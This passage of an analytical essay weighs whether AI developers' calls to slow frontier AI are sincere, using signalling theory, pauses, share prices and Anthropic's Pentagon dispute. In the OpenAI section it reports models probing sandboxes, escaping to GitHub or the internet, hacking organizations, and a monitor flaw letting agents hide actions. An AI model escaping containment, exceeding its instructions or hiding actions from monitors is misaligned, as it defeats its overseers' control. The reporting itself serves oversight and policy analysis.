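But by then, Anthropic's main requests no longer depended on everyone agreeing. In September, Amodei wrote that the three steps of his plan did not have to happen strictly in order, and he committed Anthropic only to the first. A company that wanted an excuse to do nothing would have done better to tie the steps together, so that China's refusal would block all three. The November proposal depended even less on everyone agreeing, because a federal law would bind every frontier developer in the United States at once.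 That would meet most of the condition in the June post. The law would not bind Chinese developers, though, and Amodei has not said exactly how far Anthropic would slow without them.

OpenAI's request for shared limits is harder to test because it is unclear what would count as granting it. OpenAI said that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control, but a rival could make that promise without changing anything. A better test would be for a rival to publish its own perplexity figures, name an outside body to check both companies' results, and ask OpenAI where the first limit should be. If OpenAI then named a number and accepted the checks, it would have gone well beyond its November statement. If it instead found fault with each number that others suggested, the case that it was only posturing would become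 much stronger.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, which is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and an insincere developer could use that as an excuse not to try. A company content with that excuse would probably not have asked, although it might also have hoped to be told that a joint slowdown would be illegal.

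Musk's July proposal that competitors review one another's models before release would be the easiest to test. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to let xAI examine an unreleased model if xAI did the same. Neither company would need Congress to act, and Musk would have to decide quickly whether to go through with his own proposal.

### Laws that the White House is unlikely to support

When Amodei asked for a federal law in November, developers had little reason to expect the Trump administration to agree. It had opposed even modest rules, such as Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House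 committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In September, Trump was still largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

Trager's argument is weakest when the government will probably refuse even a small demand, because a developer then gives up little by making a large one. Suppose the chances in the earlier example fall to a tenth of what they were, 0.08 for the small demand and 0.03 for the large one. The moderate developer still does better with the small demand, but by only 0.044 instead of 0.44. If a large demand brings enough praise from customers or staff to outweigh that small difference, the developer will make the large one instead. A hostile government therefore makes large demands easy for every developer, so an outsider should infer less from their size.

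The administration may have objected to Utah's bill partly because it was a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so a light federal law might have had a reasonable chance. Anthropic asked for more than that, but the larger request is probably only weak evidence of resolve, unlike Austria's in 1859, because legislation is easy to divide. Piedmont would not have made half a concession if Austria was going to attack anyway, but Congress can pass a reporting rule and leave out the speed limit, so a developer doesn't give up the first by also asking for the second. The risk of offending a hostile administration is better evidence than the size of the request that Amodei cared about the answer.

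Congress also became more likely to agree shortly before Amodei published. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. A developer that depended on refusal should have become vaguer as the new Congress approached, or asked for something that even Democrats would reject. Amodei instead became more specific and listed what a law should contain, which is moderate evidence that he wanted one.

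A posturing developer could still count on a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each house, normally 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if no Democrats defected, those Democratic majorities would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A company could therefore loudly support a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway and rely on Trump to stop it. Whether the company worked to win over those Republicans would reveal more about its intent.

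Amodei's insistence that states remain free to pass stricter laws shows how difficult it is to tell whether a clause was included in such a package to get it rejected. The White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, so few clauses were more likely to put it off. But the same clause makes the proposal more attractive to the incoming House. The leading bill there, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for letting more protective state laws stand. Eleven days later Amodei was asking for something that the White House would probably reject but the House was already moving towards.

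The FRONTIER Act also tests how developers respond when a bill offers only part of what they asked for. It is narrower than Amodei's outline, and a developer that wants strict rules should support it while asking for more. If Anthropic instead held out for the speed limit and let the bill fail, it would be acting like the posturing developer, unless it could show that the bill would make matters worse. Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI face the same choice, though the test is most informative about companies that have publicly asked for a law.

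The government has also begun to grant part of what Amodei wants. He wrote in November that the White House accord, which is voluntary, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the end of January.

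Any of these companies could meet those deadlines with a friendly auditor and limited access, so meeting them proves little. Comparing the companies should be more informative. Meta signed the accord without having publicly demanded much, so its conduct roughly shows what a company does when it only wants to satisfy the White House. If Anthropic and OpenAI give their auditors no more access than Meta does, their requests for outside scrutiny will look much less sincere. Letting the auditors inspect unreleased models and publish their findings would go beyond what the government asked.

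## How cost makes a signal credible, and what developers paid in 2026

Any company can hire a friendly auditor, so hiring one reveals little. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, uses education to show when an expensive act does reveal something. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, and the employer can't tell them apart. It pays 2 to anyone who has completed an amount of schooling *y*, and 1 to everyone else. The schooling costs an able worker *y*/2 in money and effort, and other workers *y* because they find it harder. Either kind of worker would earn 1 more by completing it. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers find it worthwhile, so the employer can tell who they are even if the schooling taught them nothing. If *y* is below 1, everyone completes the schooling, and if it is above 2, no one does.

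A signal therefore separates sincere senders from insincere ones when only the sincere find being believed worth the cost. Delaying a model has a lower net cost for a sincere developer because it also values the safety it gains. Suppose a delay costs any developer $3 billion in profit, and a sincere developer values the extra safety at $2 billion. The net cost is then $1 billion for the sincere developer and $3 billion for the insincere one. The figures in the table are invented and in billions of dollars.

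| Situation | Net price if sincere | Net price if insincere | Value of being believed | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people are watching | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Customers and staff are watching | 1 | 3 | 2 | Only the sincere developer |
| An election or share offering is near | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Carrying on would lead to a breach costing 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Both |

In the third row, the same sacrifice is no longer informative because the reward for looking careful has grown. In the fourth, even a developer that doesn't care about safety would rather stop than suffer the breach. To judge what an actual pause reveals about intent, we need to know what prompted it, what the developer gave up, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm either.

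### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its signals costly. It can tie its hands by making a public promise that will be costly to break, or sink costs by incurring them now with no way to recover them. Kai Quek added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021): instalment costs, which the sender pays later whatever it does in the meantime, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can partly recover, depending on how it behaves. CSET applied all four to AI in 2023, and the examples below come from its work.

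| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sinking costs | Now, whatever happens next | Building facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, though it may recover some | Investing in models that people can interpret |

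In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by spending money to send a signal. A leader who keeps a promise faces no penalty, but money spent on a signal is gone even if the signal works. Tying hands also makes war more likely, however, because a leader who has promised to fight can't easily back down. A developer that promises to stop at a certain level of danger takes a similar risk, since it may have to stop while its rivals continue.

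CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may count costs differently from governments. Anthropic has reason to, since its share offering and an accompanying private share sale raised about $107 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. A company with that much cash can easily give up money, but may find it much harder to give up time if its rivals are only a few months behind.

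### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

A promise ties a developer's hands only if breaking it brings audience costs, the penalty that voters, customers, staff or investors impose on someone who backs down from a public stand. Michael Tomz looked for such costs in survey experiments published in 2007. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in the other he threatened to push the invaders out by force and then did nothing. The invasion went ahead in both. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with about a third of the others.

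Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that this matters much outside a survey. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they argued that leaders seldom make unambiguous threats because they want room to retreat, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had affected the outcomes. These results are compatible with Tomz's, because his respondents read about a clear threat and a clear retreat, both of which politicians try to avoid.

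Developers also keep some discretion over their commitments. Anthropic has delayed its next model by "at least" six weeks and will decide for itself when the model is ready to train. In February, it withdrew an earlier promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Investors bought a record $81 billion of its shares nine months later, so they, at least, did not punish Anthropic for the change.

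Even a severe penalty won't deter a developer that expects to escape notice. If breaking a promise would gain a developer $1 billion and exposure would cost it $5 billion, the developer has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Staff are probably the most likely to expose a broken promise. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Jacob Young predicted that somebody at Anthropic would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. The resignations and leaks of 2026 make his prediction plausible.

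### OpenAI's pauses

The first OpenAI pause that outsiders learned about in July was small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods, whose failures led the company to pause access to it. Almost any developer would have switched the model off for a while after such failures. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. OpenAI found that the model had spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had then posted to the public site GitHub.

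The break-in at Hugging Face led to much larger pauses. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work in which they could run code or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.) OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the paper was published.

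OpenAI's explanations for the pause and the new safeguards don't quite agree. In July, Altman said that the breach had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the break-in. On 7 August, it had said that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and its published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

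So OpenAI had committed itself in advance and then did what it had promised, though *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 18 August it was already rewriting the framework. The finding about Astra is more informative than the slowdown that followed, because OpenAI ran the evaluations itself, and a company determined not to slow down could have judged the model to be just below the threshold. The finding is still only moderate evidence of sincerity, because a "critical" rating also advertises a powerful model.

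OpenAI's spending is hard to put in dollars. In early August, experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini. For comparison, Anthropic takes in $15 million about every two hours, based on the quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. The new monitoring will cost OpenAI much more than the investigation. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. This is an instalment cost, which OpenAI will keep paying as long as the monitoring runs. But OpenAI has not said what share of its computing the system covers, so outsiders can't work out the total.

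In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways onto the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

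The company later said that this pause had hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman added that OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. If he is right, diverting staff may have set OpenAI back more than the lost training time did.

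Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reviewers' findings show that OpenAI had serious repairs to make, but the company is the only source for how long the pauses lasted.

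Both long pauses seem to fit the fourth row of the first table. A developer whose agents had broken into other companies would face angry victims, regulators and perhaps lawsuits, so it would probably stop for repairs whether or not it cared about safety. The pauses should therefore raise our estimate of OpenAI's sincerity only a little, though carrying on as normal would have lowered it a lot. The most informative part of the August episode is that OpenAI kept its largest run on hold beyond the two weeks while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, instead of restarting everything at once.

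Withholding a finished model costs more than pausing training, because the developer has already paid for the training. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. An insincere developer would probably have held it back too, at least for a time, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a defective product and a customer whose agent attacked a supplier would soon leave.

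### What Anthropic held back

One of Anthropic's earliest acts of restraint may have set it back the most. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm roughly the second half of that period, because Anthropic announced in April that the model was too dangerous for the public and released a safer version in June. Only Anthropic can confirm that Mythos was ready in February.

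No known incident forced this delay. A developer that cared only about sales would have had good reason to release its best model while it was ahead. But it might also have worried about liability for cyberattacks, and calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity that a quiet delay doesn't. I still give the Mythos delay more weight than OpenAI's pauses, mainly because Anthropic could have chosen otherwise.

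When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By November, Anthropic had decided that its standards were too low for the next generation of models, and it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). That makes the delay more voluntary than OpenAI's pauses, although Anthropic had admitted in July that its models had hacked three organizations.

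Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. METR's researchers couldn't have seen training start either, because their review inside the company ended on 29 October. The best outside evidence for the delay is the share prospectus, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and in which a false statement could bring penalties. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone something, but the prospectus doesn't show how much work the postponement displaced.

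Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than that. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. The company can also use its chips during a delay for other research or to serve paying customers. RogerDearnaley, who thinks the delay is a real sacrifice, estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little time relative to its closest rival.

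Some of what Anthropic gained from the delay also has commercial value. One purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief who copied them would have much of what the company spends billions to create, so even an insincere developer might accept a short delay to protect them. The other purpose, better alignment, is closer to something only a sincere developer would delay a release for, though customers also want models that follow instructions.

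The 14-day rule requires a much smaller sacrifice. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. If the new model would make them 10% faster, then in 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken about 12.7 days with the new one, so the rule sets them back 1.3 days. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose only seven days.

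Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge the boundary, but Tech Trenches points out that he didn't say anyone would check the 14-day wait or publish a log. An insincere developer could adopt such a rule without giving up much and ignore it with little risk. But a developer with conditional intent would also be expected to start with a small step like this, since Anthropic wants the law to impose a much longer wait on everyone. If Anthropic published a log, its rivals would have something to respond to.

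Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Their salaries hardly matter to a company of this size, but losing the capabilities research they would have done might matter a good deal. This too is an instalment cost, which Anthropic could end by quietly moving people back.

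Mathur adds that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Any company that found so many issues would assign people to fix them. The number of staff who moved to alignment would therefore be better evidence of intent than the combined total, particularly if an evaluator could confirm a year later that they were still working on it.

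There are far fewer sacrifices to assess at Google, Meta and xAI. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired, so the disclosure was hardly a voluntary sacrifice. If Google was holding any model back for safety that autumn, the loss wasn't visible in its rapid releases of Gemini 4.

### Anthropic's share price as a test

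WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, from $91.88 to $106.45. If the six-week delay was expensive, news of it might have been expected to lower the price. Tech Trenches concluded from the rise that morning that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost."

Other things were pushing the price up that day, including buying by index funds, which had to own the shares by the close. MSCI, which compiles the indexes, had announced the addition around the time of the listing, so traders could have bought more than a week earlier. Buying may still have been heavy on the day.

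The shares were also recovering from a slump. They began trading at $111.50 on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 on the 25th, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%* reports that they rose 10.9% on the Friday before the essay. Other AI shares were rebounding too, and one analyst expected Anthropic's annual revenue rate to approach $90 billion. By the following Thursday the shares had reached $121.04, though no other essay had appeared.

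The timing roughly separates some of these influences. Lotz's report on the essay was online soon after 9 a.m. in New York, before trading opened at 9:30, so investors who cared about the delay could have acted on it by the first trade. That trade was at $96.62, according to MarketBeat, which was 5.2% above Friday's close. About two-thirds of the day's gain came after the opening, and index funds and the wider recovery are more likely explanations for that part. The first third may include a response to the essay, but it also reflects everything else investors had learned over the weekend.

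More importantly, the test was too weak to detect a plausible loss. If the delay makes all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late, and investors discount future money at 10% a year, the company's value should fall by about 1.1%. At Friday's valuation of about $1.7 trillion, that is roughly $19 billion, and nobody could pick out a loss of that size in a share price that had just moved by more than 10% in a day. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus a month earlier, so some of the loss may already have been in the price. The rise shows only that investors didn't expect six weeks to do the company disastrous harm.

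A clean rise in the price would not prove that Anthropic was insincere either. If investors are paying for its safety credibility, as the analyst Carolina Milanesi suggested, the delay could reduce the company's technical lead and still raise its market value. But an insincere developer that expected such a reward would have delayed too, which is the case in the third row of the first table.

Anthropic has said it will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, and that may be a better test. If the extension surprised investors and no index change fell on the same day, an outsider could compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies to get a better idea of what the extra weeks cost. An insincere developer would also find an extension harder to justify to itself, since Anthropic has already had most of the publicity.

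## Anthropic's refusal of military uses

Anthropic decided for itself how long to delay its training, but in its dispute over military uses, the government set the penalty. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company what it would lose if it kept two limits in its military contracts. The limits forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic kept both limits, was punished, and sued. The court record shows what each side had said in private.

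### From private emails to a public ban

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agencies' terms of use had always included the two limits but were otherwise permissive, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations.

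The Pentagon made the first demand in autumn 2025, when it told Anthropic during talks about a new deployment to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about those two by email and exchanged draft clauses. Amodei wrote that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

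The dispute became public in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and newspapers quoted unnamed people who knew about the talks. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the wording. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

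Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) opens with Anthropic's existing military work and says Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

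He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and she rejected the designation under the first law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the appeals court that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, and that the court didn't require any malice.

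On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case.

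Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, and the White House included the company in its September accord.

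### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its $200 million ceiling equaled about 16 days of revenue at the company's July 2025 rate, and little more than one day of revenue at its later rate of almost $17 billion a quarter.

The ban on dealing with defence contractors threatened far more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made that forecast while seeking an injunction, which then prevented much of the harm. The losses on record are smaller. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers sent worried inquiries. Adevărul's *Conflictul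 dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still estimates its lost business in the billions, but no court has confirmed that figure.

Anthropic gave its customers a calmer account. Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation wouldn't affect the vast majority of them. Both accounts could be true, since the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, but each suited its audience. Legal fees probably matter little by comparison, since two fast-moving federal cases might cost tens of millions of dollars at most.

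The government argued that Anthropic had hardly suffered, pointing to its growing revenue and rising valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company at the time. The growth also does not show that the refusal won customers, since Anthropic released much better models that year.

A gain in reputation is easier to see. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The employees' support is the most valuable to Anthropic, which competes to hire such people. If Amodei foresaw the support, refusing would have looked less damaging to him, but in February he faced a definite threat and couldn't be sure of support.

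### The agreement OpenAI signed

A few hours after the ban, Hegseth and Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place. Altman said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic.

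OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes some of the contract and describes the rest. The table compares the contract with the terms Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that its policy doesn't forbid | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols |
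| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden, whether or not it is lawful | A stated red line, which OpenAI says existing law, the contract and its own safeguards protect |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden, as beyond what Claude can do reliably | A stated red line, with models available only through the cloud and never on the devices themselves |
| Later changes in the law | No effect on the two limits | OpenAI says current surveillance and weapons rules will still apply |
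| Seeing how the military uses the model | Anthropic can't see requests or intervene | OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards and keeps its own staff involved |

The two companies' similar wording therefore set different limits. Suppose an agency could lawfully buy the location records of millions of Americans and wanted an AI model to search them. Anthropic's clause would forbid this if it amounted to mass surveillance. The general permission in OpenAI's contract would allow it, unless another clause or one of OpenAI's safeguards prevented it. Writing today's rules into the contract protects against a future government loosening them, but not against uses those rules already allow, which were what worried Amodei.

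Days later, after widespread criticism, Altman said OpenAI had negotiated stricter terms. They included language meant to prevent domestic spying and an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) found the company's explanations muddled and remained doubtful. If the additions work as Altman described, they close much of the gap on surveillance.

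OpenAI may also be better able to enforce its limits. They are looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI could use its software to detect a breach. Anthropic had only a contract, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he may have been biased, because OpenAI had just taken the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

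OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence about its intent. It gained a contract, and it improved the terms only after people complained. But it also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk, even though it stood to benefit from the designation. There is even less evidence about the intent of Google, Meta and xAI. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth said in the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

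### The government's case

Michael argued on CNBC that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons, so a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to it. He has also said that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits in December 2025, but only if officials called the company in real time for permission. A commander could reasonably object to that, because it isn't obvious what counts as "mass surveillance," and a private company would be deciding in the middle of an operation. Amodei also doesn't answer to voters, who can remove a president who misuses AI.

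The appeals court accepted much of this in September, when it held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Amodei also accepted part of it, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic could still decline to supply a product for a use it considered unsafe.

The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon also accepted safeguards that OpenAI itself runs, so it can't have objected to every form of control by a supplier. Even if the government is right that suppliers shouldn't set military policy, Anthropic could have been wholly sincere in trying to set it.

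### Other explanations for the refusal

Amodei may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting, and his two threats contradicted each other. But refusing was still a large gamble. If Anthropic stood to lose $3 billion, even a 10% chance that Hegseth meant it made the expected loss $300 million, more than the whole contract was worth. Anthropic also kept its limits after the threat proved real. That persistence is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because giving in might not have lifted the ban. Government lawyers later argued that the company might tamper with its models whatever contract it signed.

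The refusal may have been branding. Hegseth called it "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo recommending the designation accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations. Amodei did argue his case in public, through an essay, an interview and a statement. If Lin is right that the government was punishing criticism, it might have punished a quieter refusal less severely. But the emails count against the branding explanation, because Amodei took the same position in private and offered to leave quietly, which would have given up most of the publicity. The limits were also nearly two years old by then and dated from the Biden administration, so Anthropic didn't invent them for a quarrel with Trump.

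Staff pressure is also plausible, since some employees who joined Anthropic for its caution might have left if it had given in. No public evidence shows that they threatened to leave. If they did, the refusal is weaker evidence of Amodei's own beliefs but almost as strong evidence of what the company will do, at least on issues its staff care about as much as this one.

The limit on weapons also has an ordinary commercial reason, since any manufacturer, whatever its values, has good reason to forbid a use if it thinks its product will fail. Amodei said that autonomous warfare was beyond what "today's technology" could do safely and reliably, so this limit might disappear as Claude improves. He objected to surveillance as a threat to democratic values, and a better model would increase that threat.

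### How far the evidence carries over

Hegseth had named most of the penalties before Amodei answered, and other suppliers were ready to take the work. Anthropic held back even though its rivals did not, so its refusal is good evidence of unconditional intent on these two limits, and probably the best that any developer provided in 2026.

Anthropic's refusal makes some of its public demands more credible than others. In June, Amodei asked for legal limits on the government's purchase of personal data. Anthropic had just lost business over surveillance, so it probably meant the request. It would also gain commercially from such a law, because its competitors could no longer win contracts by accepting uses it refuses.

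The refusal reveals much less about pacing, because Anthropic could give up every military contract without delaying the training of its next model. As a rough illustration, suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that Anthropic does or doesn't sincerely hold the two limits, and that 70% of sincere companies would have refused Hegseth, against 15% of insincere ones. After the refusal, the outsider should think it 82% likely that Anthropic is sincere about the limits. Suppose also that a company sincere about the limits has a 60% chance of wanting a law on pacing, and any other company 40%. The probability that Anthropic wants that law then rises only from 50% to 56%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks that all of Anthropic's safety positions come from the same convictions would set the 60% and 40% further apart.

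Opponents can now use Anthropic's public warnings against it in court, which makes the warnings slightly riskier to repeat. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a group aligned with Trump has cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. Amodei still published his November essay later that month.

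The strongest reason for caution about pacing is that Anthropic withdrew its conditional promise to pause training in February, the same month it refused to change its limits for the Pentagon.

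## Whether developers keep the commitments they publish

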